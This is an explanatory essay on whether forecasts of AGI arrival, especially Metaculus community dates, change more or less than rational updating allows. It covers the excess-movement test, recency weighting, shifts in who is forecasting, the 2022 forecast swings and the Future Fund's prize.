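Here n is the number of changes. With 400 changes, an average excess of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, Z is 2. A rational forecaster's Z would be at least that far from zero only about 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when total movement is at least 3, which would require about 55 paths like the one in the table.

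The equation also implies that someone at 50% should have an average total movement of 0.25 by the time they learn the answer. Each one-point change contributes 0.0001, so Thomas Kwa points out in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that a forecast that moves only in one-point steps would need about 2,500 of them. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, that would mean four or five a week. With ten-point steps, 25 would be enough. Kwa was discussing the chance that AI destroys humanity, but the arithmetic is the same for the chance of AGI by a given date.

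A critic replied to Kwa that evidence may not arrive evenly. If the only news is whether the event has happened yet, a forecast that starts at 50% will change by about a tenth of a point a week, with one large jump if the event happens. The critic and Kwa later agreed that some reasonable models, but not all, produce a one-point change in most weeks. So an AGI forecast that changes by several points in a month isn't suspicious in itself, and neither is one that barely changes for a year.

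People who forecast world events seem to revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, which suggests that excess movement is partly a personal habit. Careless reporting probably doesn't explain the excess, because in a simulation, random errors large enough to spread reports of a 50% belief over a range of about 20 points added only 8%. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes.

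The test has a weakness that matters for AGI forecasts. It detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%, so a change that starts at exactly 50% adds nothing to the excess, however foolish the change is. A yes-or-no question on whether AGI will arrive by the Metaculus community's median date would start at 50%, where the test can't detect anything. Questions about much earlier or later dates would be more useful.

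The other weakness is that the test requires probabilities, while most published AGI forecasts are dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster, because a tiny chance of an extreme outcome can balance any number of ordinary changes. A test of expected dates would also require the forecaster's variance, since the expected movement of the mean equals the expected reduction in variance. This is one reason the dispute over the swings in Metaculus's main AGI date is hard to settle from a chart.

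### The test on Metaculus

*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) applied the test to 5,335 Metaculus questions, including 199 in the artificial intelligence category. The last row of the table gives the ratio Augenblick and Rabin recommend, average movement divided by average uncertainty reduction, which should be close to 1.

| | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 5,335 | 199 |
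| Average movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
| Average uncertainty reduction | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
| Average excess movement | 0.0047 | 0.0075 |
| Movement divided by uncertainty reduction | 1.25 | 1.52 |

The AI forecasts moved about 50% more than their uncertainty fell, but Grilo could not reject rational updating. He tested each question separately and averaged the results, which gave a mean Z of 0.105 for the 199 AI questions. If the questions were independent and each Z had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as expected under rational updating, the average would have a standard error of about 0.07, so 0.105 could easily be chance.

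This result is weak evidence that the AI forecasts were rational. The test needs a total movement of 3 to be reliable, but the average AI question had a movement of only 0.0219, so the results for individual questions mean little. All 199 questions together had a movement of about 4.4, enough for a single pooled test, but Grilo doesn't report one.

The data have other limits. Grilo used only the second half of each question's life because he assumed early community predictions are less reliable, so he may have excluded some of the least rational movement. He also included questions about numbers and dates, converting each forecast into a position between the lowest and highest answers Metaculus allowed. A forecast halfway along that range then counts as a probability of 50%, with an uncertainty of 0.25, even if the forecasters are nearly sure of the answer. For such questions p(1 − p) is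 only the maximum possible uncertainty, so comparing it with movement isn't a proper test.

The AI questions probably weren't independent either. If AI progresses faster than people expected, forecasts on many of them will move at once. If the correlation between questions were just 0.1, 199 questions would carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

Even a clear pass wouldn't have shown that the forecasts were accurate. Grilo reports Metaculus's own figures for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. The community prediction scored 0.126 over all questions and 0.237 on AI questions, which is little better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

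Grilo also found that questions with more excess movement had less accurate forecasts. The correlation was 0.26 across 1,374 yes-or-no questions and 0.36 across 33 on AI. A commenter on the post pointed out that people change their forecasts most when surprising facts emerge, and that questions with surprises are harder to predict in the first place. The correlation therefore doesn't show that people made their forecasts worse by changing them.

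### Testing for slow updating

Forecasters can also err by taking in news too slowly. If they move only part of the way at first and catch up later, each upward revision makes another one more likely. Under the martingale rule, the next revision should average zero whatever the last one was, so successive revisions should be uncorrelated:

E[(p₃ − p₂)(p₂ − p₁)] = 0

The excess movement test isn't well suited to detecting successive revisions in the same direction. A forecast that climbs from 0.30 to 0.60 in three equal steps has an excess movement of +0.06, while one that climbs from 0.60 to 0.90, also in three equal steps, has −0.12. A test of the correlation between revisions would detect the pattern in both cases.

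Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 tests of this kind on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, successive revisions were positively correlated. This could mean that forecasters are slow to understand news or reluctant to admit how much their views have changed. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982. They concluded that forecasters processed news slowly, in a pattern that fits a reluctance to appear inconsistent by making large, rapid changes.

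Metaculus does better on this test. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* analyzed about 1,000 yes-or-no questions in response to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had noticed a forecast about a war falling almost every day and wondered why nobody had anticipated the trend. In general, a forecast that rose one day was more likely to fall the next, probably because a few careless entries can briefly push the community prediction away from its usual level. On questions with many forecasters, forecasts had a slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction, with a correlation of roughly 0.1, but this tendency was gone after two days, and the author was not sure it existed at all.

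A test of daily changes can't rule out slower trends. If forecasters took two years to accept that AI was progressing faster than they had thought, the correlation between one day's revision and the next day's would be tiny, and noise could easily hide it.

### Weak news and strong news

Nordhaus found forecasters who moved too slowly, while Augenblick and Rabin found forecasters who moved too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a possible explanation for both. People have only a rough sense of how informative a piece of news is, so they treat all news as if it were closer to medium strength.

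In the main part of their experiment, 500 people judged which of two equally likely states was true after receiving a single clue. The clues had 16 different strengths. People overreacted to clues that should have moved them from 50% to less than 60%, and treated the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were. They underreacted to clues that should have moved them above 67%. Overreaction gave way to underreaction at 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

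Augenblick and colleagues summarise the pattern in a formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The formula implies the following forecasts for someone who starts at 50%:

| Likelihood ratio | Correct forecast | Forecast the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 51% | 52% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 56% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
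| 3 | 75% | 72% |
| 9 | 90% | 83% |

The errors for weak clues look small, but they can add up over hundreds of news stories. A different group saw several clues at once and reacted too little to the number of clues. It is therefore unclear whether someone reading a stream of weak news about AI would move their forecast too far overall, or whether that depends on reading the news one item at a time.

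The pattern also appears when people have money at stake. Augenblick and colleagues examined over five million bets on more than 20,000 sporting events, along with option prices, which reflect traders' expectations of the American stock market. They couldn't observe how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time left before the outcome as a substitute. News is usually weaker evidence about the stock market three months from now than about the market tomorrow. As predicted, prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and often too little near the end. For stock options, the switch came about two weeks before the contract expired.

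AGI may be years away, and a typical new benchmark score or essay is weak evidence of exactly when it will arrive. If the pattern holds, forecasters will overreact to most of this news and underreact to the rare item that should change their forecast a great deal. But participants in the experiment and the markets usually learned the outcomes within months. The events were also familiar and recurring, so participants could learn how much each kind of news matters. AGI forecasters have had no such practice, which might make their errors larger.

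### Predictable updating and "just update all the way"

Someone who notices that their forecast keeps moving in one direction may hear the advice to "just update all the way", meaning to work out where the trend is heading and move the forecast there now.

A good argument supports this advice. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance. They also think there is a 75% chance that next year's models will be able to run month-long projects alone, and they know that seeing this happen would raise their AGI forecast to 40%. These numbers are inconsistent, because even if the forecast would fall to zero otherwise, today's forecast should be at least 0.75 × 40%, or 30%.

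People can easily make this mistake because a working model is more vivid than a future one, so using it may surprise them even if they expected it. A forecaster can check for this by imagining that the expected model has already arrived and asking what their AGI forecast would then be. If it would be much higher than today's, they should either raise today's forecast or ask whether they would be overreacting.

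The martingale rule also limits the chance that a forecaster at p will ever reach a higher probability q to at most p / q. Someone at 5%, for example, should see at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 20%. If the chance were any greater, their average future forecast would be above 5% even if it fell to zero in every other case. A sceptic who says 1% but sees more than a one in ten chance of saying 10% in a few years should raise the forecast now.

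But a steady trend isn't always a sign of this mistake. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes someone who believes that either AI will cause a catastrophe or somebody will find a way to make it safe first. This person's forecast of catastrophe should rise slightly every month without a solution and fall sharply if somebody finds one. Jumping to the end of the upward trend would mean ignoring the chance that somebody will.

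A commenter under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives a similar example with a ten-sided die. Someone rolls it once a day for ten days, and people forecast whether a zero will come up. The correct forecast starts at 65%. If no zero appears, the forecast should fall every day, to 41% after five days and 10% after nine. Anyone who noticed the trend on the fifth day and dropped their forecast straight to 0% would be wrong 41% of the time.

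Even when a trend in someone's forecasts does come from an error, jumping ahead to where the trend points may make the error worse. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* points out that the error may be double counting, in which case the forecast may already have moved too far and should go part of the way back. It's impossible to tell from the trend alone whether a forecaster is reacting too slowly to new evidence or counting old evidence twice.

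The slogan works best when a forecaster's doubts rest on one specific obstacle. If they think AGI is far away only because AI can't learn from experience, and a company then shows that it can, they have no reason to spread the change in their forecast over several years. They could invent a new obstacle, but they should ask themselves why they hadn't mentioned it before.

Forecasters should correct mistakes even if doing so makes them look inconsistent. A person who realises that 5% was always too low and moves to 30% adds 0.225 of excess movement in a single step. Under the test, this counts as evidence of irrationality, even though the forecast has improved. The result is right in a sense, but the error was in the old forecast rather than in the decision to change it.

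### Why a failed test doesn't identify the cause

Several errors produce the same result on these tests. Augenblick and Rabin show that overreacting to new evidence and giving too little weight to what one already knew both cause excess movement. Overreaction makes people more certain than a rational person who saw the same evidence, while neglecting earlier evidence leaves them less certain. To tell the two errors apart, we would need to know what a rational person would have believed, and we don't know that for AGI.

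A group's forecast can also fail the test when every member is rational. Suppose a platform averages its users' forecasts, and every user gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance. An equal number of newcomers join, all at 60%, and later leave. Nobody changes their mind, but the average goes from 20% to 40% and back, which is 0.08 of movement with no reduction in uncertainty.

Averaging forecasts can hide errors as well as create them. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) cites research on economic forecasts in which the average forecast underreacted to news, while individual forecasters tended to overreact on several variables. If the same is true of AGI forecasts, the average could respond slowly to an essay even though each forecaster responds too strongly to whatever they happened to read.

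Farmer and colleagues also show that perfectly rational forecasters can fail these tests for decades. They simulated forecasters who applied Bayes' rule to real American interest rates but had to learn how rates behave in the long run as they went. The simulated forecasts had the same apparent flaws as professional forecasts, including errors that were predictable from recent revisions.

The reason was their starting beliefs. In a further simulation with a known right answer, forecasters who began by underestimating how long changes in interest rates last seemed to underreact to news, those who began by overestimating it seemed to overreact, and those who began with the correct values passed the test. The starting beliefs were reasonable and allowed for considerable doubt, but the data contained so little information about the long run that the forecasters were still far from the truth after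 70 years of learning.

The martingale rule averages over all the futures a forecaster considers possible, but a test can use only the one that happened. A forecaster who reasonably expected AI progress to slow down, and then watched it speed up, might move their AGI date earlier year after year without making a mistake or violating the rule. AGI will arrive only once, so we can't rerun history to find out whether their forecast errors would have cancelled out.

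We also can't use these tests to determine whether an essay changed anyone's forecast. An essay with good evidence can move forecasts a long way without creating excess movement on average, if readers respond to it correctly. A misleading essay might create clear excess movement, but so might careless new forecasters who joined the same week and never read it.

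## How a platform's AGI date can move when nobody changes their mind

A platform's forecast can move without anyone changing their mind because careless newcomers join, people leave, or the platform changes how much each remaining forecast counts. Metaculus's help pages include an example with three forecasters on a five-day question. Alex predicts 80% throughout. Bailey predicts 60% and withdraws after the third day. Cedar joins on the second day and predicts 20%. The community prediction starts at 70%, drops to 60% when Cedar joins, and drops to 50% when Bailey leaves.

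### How Metaculus combines forecasts

That example leaves out the extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent forecasts. The full calculation has four steps:

1. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast. It ignores people who have withdrawn and, by default, bots.
2. It puts the forecasts in order of age and numbers them from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest).
3. It gives forecast number i a weight proportional to e^√i, so newer forecasts count for more.
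4. On a yes-or-no question, it takes the weighted median. On a date question, each person has entered a whole probability distribution, so it takes the weighted average of the distributions and publishes the median of the result.

According to Metaculus, about √N people have to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially. This follows from the weights, since the newest √N forecasts hold around 40% of the total. The first k forecasts have a total weight roughly proportional to √k × e^√k, so removing the newest √N forecasts lowers √k by about 0.5 and leaves about e^(−½), or 61%, of the weight.

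| Forecasters (N) | Newest √N | Their share of the weight | Share held by the older half | Equivalent number of equally weighted forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 43% | 4% | 34 |
| 354 | 19 | 42% | 0.3% | 69 |
| 1,900 | 44 | 41% | 0.0002% | 168 |

The last column is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each forecast's weight. If everyone's errors were independent, this would be the number of equally weighted forecasts whose average is just as noisy. The main AGI question has about 1,900 forecasters, but by this measure the community prediction is about as noisy as the average of 170 people. Removing the older half of the forecasts would not noticeably change the community prediction.

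Forecasters can gain weight in a platform's combined forecast without changing their own predictions. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that enters a new forecast at the user's old value. If 44 people pressed it in the same week on the main AGI question, together they would hold about 40% of the weight. If they expected AGI earlier than other recent forecasters, the published date would move earlier.

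Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, but this hardly affects the AGI question. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner updates or reaffirms it. On a question open for a year, that is about five weeks. The AGI question stays open until 2199, so a forecast made on the day it opened will lapse in 2038.

Recency weighting is useful because many people never update their forecasts, and their old numbers don't reflect later news. But it also makes the community prediction depend heavily on who visited the page lately. *Kairosis*, a paper from the University of York, proposes replacing fixed weights with a method that estimates when the forecasts last changed in character and gives most of the weight to those made since then. The method outperformed standard ones, and *Kairosis* recommends it especially for geopolitical tournaments. But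 a crowd of newcomers with early dates would also look like a change in the forecasts, so the method wouldn't reveal whether anyone had changed their mind.

### Separating changed minds from a changed group

A composition change is a shift in a group's forecast caused by people joining or leaving. Suppose five people have median dates of 2032, 2036, 2043, 2050 and 2060, and a platform publishes the middle one, 2043. Two people with dates of 2030 and 2031 then join. The middle date is now 2036, seven years earlier, even though none of the original five changed their forecast.

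The mean would have moved by about four years, from 2044 to 2040. The median moves further here because the original dates near the middle are far apart, so a shift of one person moves it seven years. Any two new dates before 2036 would have moved the median by the same amount.

Giving recent forecasts more weight makes the change larger. With the weights Metaculus uses, the two newcomers would have 47% of the total weight, and the weighted median of the seven dates would be 2032, regardless of the order in which the other five forecast. Metaculus averages whole distributions on date questions, so its actual calculation would give a somewhat different date, but the newcomers would still have 47% of the weight.

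Because Metaculus takes a weighted average, we can split a change in the community's probability of AGI by any fixed date into four exact parts. Let p be a person's probability, w their share of the weight and F the community's probability. A prime marks the value after the change, Δ is the change in a quantity, and a bar is the average of its values before and after. Then:

ΔF = Σ w̄ × Δp (revisions by people who stayed)
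 + Σ (p̄ − F̄) × Δw (changes in the weights of people who stayed)
 + Σ w′ × (p′ − F̄) (people who joined)
 − Σ w × (p − F̄) (people who left)

Here is an invented group that forecasts whether AGI will arrive by 2036:

| | Weight before | Forecast before | Weight after | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Ben | 30% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Carl | 20% | 20% | left | left |
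| Dana | not yet joined | not yet joined | 40% | 70% |
| Community | | 31% | | 54% |

The community's probability has risen by 23 points, which moves its median date from after 2036 to before 2036. Ben is the only person who changed his mind, and his revision accounts for 3.5 points. Dana's arrival adds 11 points and Carl's departure adds 4.5. The remaining 4 points come from the new weights, mainly because Ana's sceptical forecast now counts for less.

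The four parts can share causes. Ana's forecast received less weight because Ben updated his and Dana joined. If Ben had raised his forecast because he saw the community prediction rise, Dana's arrival would also have caused part of his revision.

### The history of the Metaculus AGI dates

The community prediction on the main AGI question has reversed direction several times since the question opened. The dates for 2020 to 2022 come mostly from forum comments written at the time.

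| When | Median date for AGI | Forecasters, where known |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Early April 2022 | 2043, then 2039 | 298 |
| Later in April 2022 | 2036 | 354 |
| July 2022 | June 2036 | |
| September 2022 | July 2043 | |
| Spring 2023 | About 2033 | |
| July 2023 | October 2031 | |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 1,437 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 1,499 |
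| July 2025 | 2033 | |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | About 1,900 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | About 1,900 |

In the first big move, the median went from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021. Calendar drift can explain only a year or so of that. One forum user wondered whether forecasters were disappointed that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4, the successor to its best-known language model.

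Between July and September 2022, the median moved seven years further into the future, which is harder to explain because AI research had no obvious setback. The question had only a few hundred forecasters then, so about 20 new or updated forecasts could have had 40% of the weight in the median.

There is better data for the winter of 2024–25, when the AGI date moved 21 months earlier between the December and February readings and at least 62 people joined. These newcomers made up 4% of all forecasters, but they would have had 56% of the weight in the community forecast if nobody else had updated in those weeks. In December, Metaculus users put a 25% chance on AGI by July 2027 and 50% by January 2032. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, the community gave AGI by April 2030 a 40% chance in December, which rose to 50% by February. The newcomers could have produced the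 whole shift if they gave AGI by April 2030 a 58% chance on average.

There is no proof that newcomers moved the date. Some existing forecasters must have updated, which would have reduced the newcomers' weight. But Metaculus reported record numbers of new forecasters in early 2025, including more than 17,000 people who had registered for a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater. Anyone who entered the contest could also have looked at the AGI question.

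By July 2025, the date had then moved about three years later, according to the online explainer *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* *AI 2027* was published during that period, in April. The date had returned to April 2030 by December 2026, but this doesn't mean that forecasters had gone back to their old opinion, because the two April 2030 readings could come from mostly different people. About 400 more people had joined since February 2025, and under the weighting formula the original 1,499 would have less than 1% of the weight if none of them had updated.

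The spread of the forecast also narrowed by three years between February 2025 and the second half of 2026, when the middle half of Metaculus users' distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The early end had to move later as time passed. But the late end moved a year and a half earlier, so the community had also become more confident that AGI wouldn't take until the late 2030s.

The date for the easier question has moved just as sharply. The Decoder reported that the date for weakly general AI went from October 2042 to January 2026 in the year or so to July 2023. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) still showed a date in 2026 in February 2025, but by the second half of 2026 it showed September 2027. January 2026 had passed by then, so at least part of the move to 2027 was unavoidable.

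### Spring 2022

The forecast date's drop in April 2022 is a useful case because many people discussed it as it happened. In the first days of the month, Google published PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The robotics researchers Andy Zeng and Karol Hausman also posted about new work that connected language models to other AI systems and to robots.

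An anonymous user of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, responded with *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), the user gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In an earlier version, quoted in comments, the user made the stronger claim that it was "quite likely" that AGI was two to five years away.

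The post combined new evidence with an argument. In the comments, the author wrote that the new papers had demonstrated many of the parts needed for a system that could plan and act in the real world as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does on a board. The author didn't expect joining the parts to work immediately, but gave it a better than 30% chance of working after about five years of research. One critic under the fire-alarm post accepted that PaLM meant faster progress in language models, but doubted that this would carry over to the many fields with little data. The critic strongly disagreed that AGI had even a 10% chance of arriving within ten years.

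On 10 April the author retracted the post, calling it "rash and ill-conceived". The author withdrew the call to raise an alarm, which they no longer thought would lead to a useful response, but still stood by the forecast's probabilities. Readers who had adopted an earlier AGI date because of the post therefore had no new reason to change it back.

When someone objected that the Metaculus date had hardly moved, another user replied that it was already moving. The question had 298 forecasters, so by the rule of thumb 17 or 18 forecasts could shift the median. Almost that many had come in during the past week, and the median had gone from 2043 to 2039. It soon reached 2036, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a massive update and attributed it to the recent papers.

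Commenters there noticed that about 60 people had joined the question in the previous few days, and that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 (25%) over the previous month. One commenter suspected that the papers, the panic on LessWrong and attention from a popular blog had attracted many visitors, who might have been thoughtful people reacting to new evidence or might have been following the crowd. Another asked whether existing forecasters had moved to earlier dates or new forecasters had predicted earlier dates when they joined.

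The second explanation is more plausible under the weighting formula than it looks from the head count. The 70 newcomers were a fifth of all forecasters, but they would have had 87% of the weight if no existing forecaster had updated that month. If 70 existing forecasters had also updated, mixed in at random among the newcomers, the newcomers would still have had about half the weight.

An essay could move a public forecast without persuading anyone, by sending people to the question who already expected AGI soon. Those who join are unlikely to be a fair sample of its readers, because someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away has less reason to open an account and say so after reading that it may be three years away. The first commenter to suggest a change in who was forecasting pointed out that newcomers' views are informative too, and that in a market with real money it would make no difference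 whose they were. That is true if the newcomers know something the others don't, but if they all read the same post, their forecasts may add little to what it says.

But newcomers can't explain the whole drop. The median had already fallen from 2047 in October to 2043 before the busiest week in April, which accounts for about four of the eleven years. At least one person also changed his mind that spring. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single AI system that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. David Johnston, a Metaculus forecaster, commented on an essay by Jotto999 (2022) that the news had moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026.

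Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to build one system that handled both language tasks and games, which suggests he was forecasting the "weakly general" question rather than the harder one. Gato removed that doubt, so his forecast changed partly because his view of what researchers would choose to build had changed. He also said he deferred somewhat to the community, whose forecast was 2042 when his was 2034. When newcomers move the community's date, people who defer to it as he did have a reason to change their own forecasts.

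### The records that would settle it

To find out what happened in April 2022, we would need every forecast on the question, with the date it was made and an anonymous code for the forecaster. An analyst could then compare the AGI dates that the same people predicted before and after the papers came out, recalculate the community prediction without anyone who joined in April, and apply the four-way split above.

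This would still leave out people who had changed their minds but not their published forecasts. It would also count newcomers as a composition change even if the papers had just persuaded them, because nobody recorded what they thought before. Asking newcomers what they would have said a month ago would help, though people don't always remember accurately.

Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of the AGI question. Metaculus lets programmers download the community prediction, the number of forecasters and the number of forecasts, but these don't show who changed their forecast. The two counts do limit how many forecasts existing forecasters could have made. If a question gains 70 forecasters and 100 forecasts in a month, the newcomers made at least 70 of those forecasts, so existing forecasters made at most 30. If it gains 70 forecasters and 500 forecasts, the newcomers could still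 explain a change in the community prediction, but there is more room for revisions by existing forecasters to explain it. The people who argued about April 2022 cited only the number of forecasters, so even this rough check can't be done with the figures they gave.

### Whether Yudkowsky deserved credit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AGI since the 2000s, saw the fall in Metaculus's dates as support for his own views. On 18 April 2022, he mocked the community for moving its date up by about five years over evidence that hadn't changed his own view. He asked what the community would predict its own forecast to be in three years, implying that it would have to move again. After the dates fell further in May, he called this a successful advance prediction, though "something of a meta one".

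In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession without naming a date and claims credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argues that people who want a reputation as forecasters should publish unambiguous forecasts in advance, with probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky hadn't done this for AGI.

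Kokotajlo thought this was partly unfair because Yudkowsky had never said he had a great track record. In response, Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also agreed with Yudkowsky that forecasters should have updated sooner, since Gato combined components that researchers had published years earlier. He believed his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he wouldn't call that a track record. He thought it reasonable for people who don't know the field to trust Metaculus instead.

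In late 2021, before the Metaculus date fell, Yudkowsky acknowledged that his behaviour suggested a median "well before 2050". A defender called this a real but small piece of evidence in his favour, and said the Metaculus date had fallen from 2052 to 2035. If it started at 2047 instead, according to a forum comment from April 2022, Yudkowsky's statement was not so different from what the community already thought. Without a full distribution from him, we can't say how much better he did than the community.

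A commenter with experience of Metaculus gave a more damaging reply. The commenter put an 80% chance on the AGI date moving at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance on it moving at least five years later. These predictions are compatible because the two moves could happen at different times. Both moves happened within months. The date was 28 June 2036 at one point in July 2022, 30 July 2043 in September and 13 March 2038 some time after that.

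If an ordinary forecaster would have given the five-year fall an 80% chance, the likelihood ratio in favor of someone who had been certain of it is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. By Bayes' rule, this would barely change our opinion of who is the better forecaster.

Yudkowsky had a stronger point if he meant that the direction was predictable. Under the martingale rule, rational forecasters who expect their estimate to fall should lower it now. But one fall can't show that the direction was predictable, and the estimate rose that summer. If most of the fall came from people who had been reading LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's writing has had great influence, then his readers had joined the question, and the forecasters he was criticising may not have come round to his view.

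The same commenter defended the forecasters against the charge of incompetence, saying that users knew Metaculus was full of inconsistencies. A question with harder criteria could have an earlier date than an easier one, and the community at that point gave a 4% chance that AGI already existed. But nearly all the forecasters were unpaid volunteers, facing thousands of questions with pages of rules each. Only 601 people had more than 1,000 points, a score someone could reach by forecasting on six questions in under an hour. The most active forecasters burned out from the constant updating. The commenter concluded that finding a mistake on one question didn't make someone a better forecaster than the people who had left it there, and advised critics to win a tournament instead.

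This is a good defence of the forecasters, but it makes the published date less informative. If people leave known errors in place because fixing them takes too long, some later movement will come from somebody finally fixing them, which an outsider may mistake for a response to the news.

Inconsistencies of this kind still exist. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for weakly general AI, with the first superintelligent AI following about 28 months later, in January 2030. The median date for general AI was later still, November 2030, even though a superintelligent system should easily qualify as general AI. This isn't a strict contradiction, because adding a median gap to a median date doesn't always give the median date of the later event. But only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general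 AI, and those 357 may not have had the general AI date in mind.

### Why a trend line doesn't predict AGI

By spring 2023, the main AGI date had moved so much earlier that people began to ask where it would end up. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plotted the predicted date against the day of the forecast and fitted a straight line. The predicted date was moving 5.5 years earlier for every year that passed. The commenter extended the line and found that the predicted date would meet the current date on 9 October 2025, when forecasters would expect AGI immediately.

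When October 2025 came, the community's median was October 2033.

The calculation had been fragile from the start. The user first got a slope of 6.5 years per year, then 5.5 after downloading the data again. Another user suggested using only forecasts from 2022 onwards, which gave a slope of 16 years per year and put AGI on 31 October 2023. The AGI dates from the two lines differ by almost two years because the forecast date had been rising through 2021 before it fell, so the result depends on how much of that rise the line includes. The longer line also fitted the latest data badly, giving about 2040 for April 2023 when the actual forecast was about 2033.

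One commenter saw a sharp bend in the chart in December 2021 but couldn't think of anything that had happened then, since PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato all came out months later. Another thought the data were too noisy to identify the month. This commenter suggested that there was instead one steep drop in early 2022 and little change afterwards, in which case there was no steady trend to extend.

Even a trend line that fitted past forecasts perfectly would be a poor guide to future ones. Extending it assumes that people will keep revising their forecasts in the same direction at the same speed, but forecasters who expected that would already have changed their forecasts. The line also can't show whether the people answering the question next year will resemble those answering it now.

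Extrapolating the 2025 trend gives an equally odd result in the other direction. Between February and October, the predicted date moved from April 2030 to October 2033, a rate of about five years later per year. Because the date was moving away faster than time was passing, the same reasoning that gave AGI in October 2025 would imply that AGI never arrives.

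## Prizes and experiments that tried to change forecasters' minds

Prize contests and experiments can reveal more than a chart of the Metaculus AGI date, which can't show who changed their mind or what they had been reading. Organisers know who took part and can ask for forecasts before and after. Since 2022 several have tried to change people's views of AI, but experienced forecasters have barely changed theirs.

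### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for published analysis that changed its forecasts about AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 1 January 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. He defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world as much as such AI would. Analysis that moved the 2043 forecast down to 10% or up to 45% would win $500,000, and analysis that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. Similar prizes applied to his 15% forecast of a catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

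These probabilities were Beckstead's own, meaning the odds at which he would have bet on either side. They affected how the fund would spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and he thought too few outsiders had examined them. He also wanted to test the common complaint that experts could easily explain what was wrong with speculation about AGI but didn't bother to.

Beckstead cited several reports in support of his 20% estimate. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power supported Beckstead's belief that computers would eventually do what brains can. Tom Davidson's 2021 report estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 before considering any detailed model of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing AGI might need, and Beckstead said its conclusion was similar to his own. But he said he had long believed the main points for which he cited Carlsmith and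 Davidson, and that he was citing the best statements of them, so even a forecaster who lists his sources may not have got his views from them.

Under the martingale rule, someone at 20% can give at most 0.20 / 0.45, or 44%, to ever reaching 45%. The chance must also be at least 20%, because the forecast will end at 100% if AGI arrives in time. The same reasoning gives a range for each of the other thresholds:

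| Prize | Forecast needed to win | Likelihood ratio needed | Chance of ever getting there, for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 45% | 3.3 | 20% to 44% |
| $500,000 | 10% | 0.44 | 80% to 89% |
| $1.5 million | 75% | 12 | 20% to 27% |
| $1.5 million | 3% | 0.12 | 80% to 82% |

The low thresholds look easy to reach because the forecast would fall as time passed without AGI. Beckstead's numbers implied an 80% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2043, and in that case his forecast would fall below 10% and then 3% even if nobody wrote an essay. These ranges cover everything that might happen over twenty years, but the contest was to last three months and only essays counted, so the chance of paying out a large prize was much smaller.

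It is hard for one essay to provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.3 when the judge has already read the main reports. A large prize also gives people a reason to argue for big changes in the forecast whether or not the facts support them, so a careful judge should discount every entry slightly.

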